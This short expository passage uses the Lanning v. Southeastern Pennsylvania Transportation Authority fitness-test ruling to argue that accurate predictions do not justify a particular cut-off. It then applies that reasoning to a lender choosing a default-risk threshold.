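Accurate predictions do not show where to set a cut-off. In *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), a federal appeals court considered a rule requiring transit police applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which excluded many more women than men. The authority argued that fitter officers do the job better. The court accepted that fitness was relevant but rejected the idea that more fitness is always better, and required the authority to show that its cut-off measured the minimum needed to do the job successfully.

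A lender has to make the same kind of choice. If it refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 7%, it turns away the whole lower band, whose risk is correctly predicted at 8%. If it sets the limit at 10%, it accepts them all. Under the standard in *Lanning*, the lender would have to explain why it cannot do business at 8%. That depends on its costs and the rates it may charge, not on how well its model predicts default.
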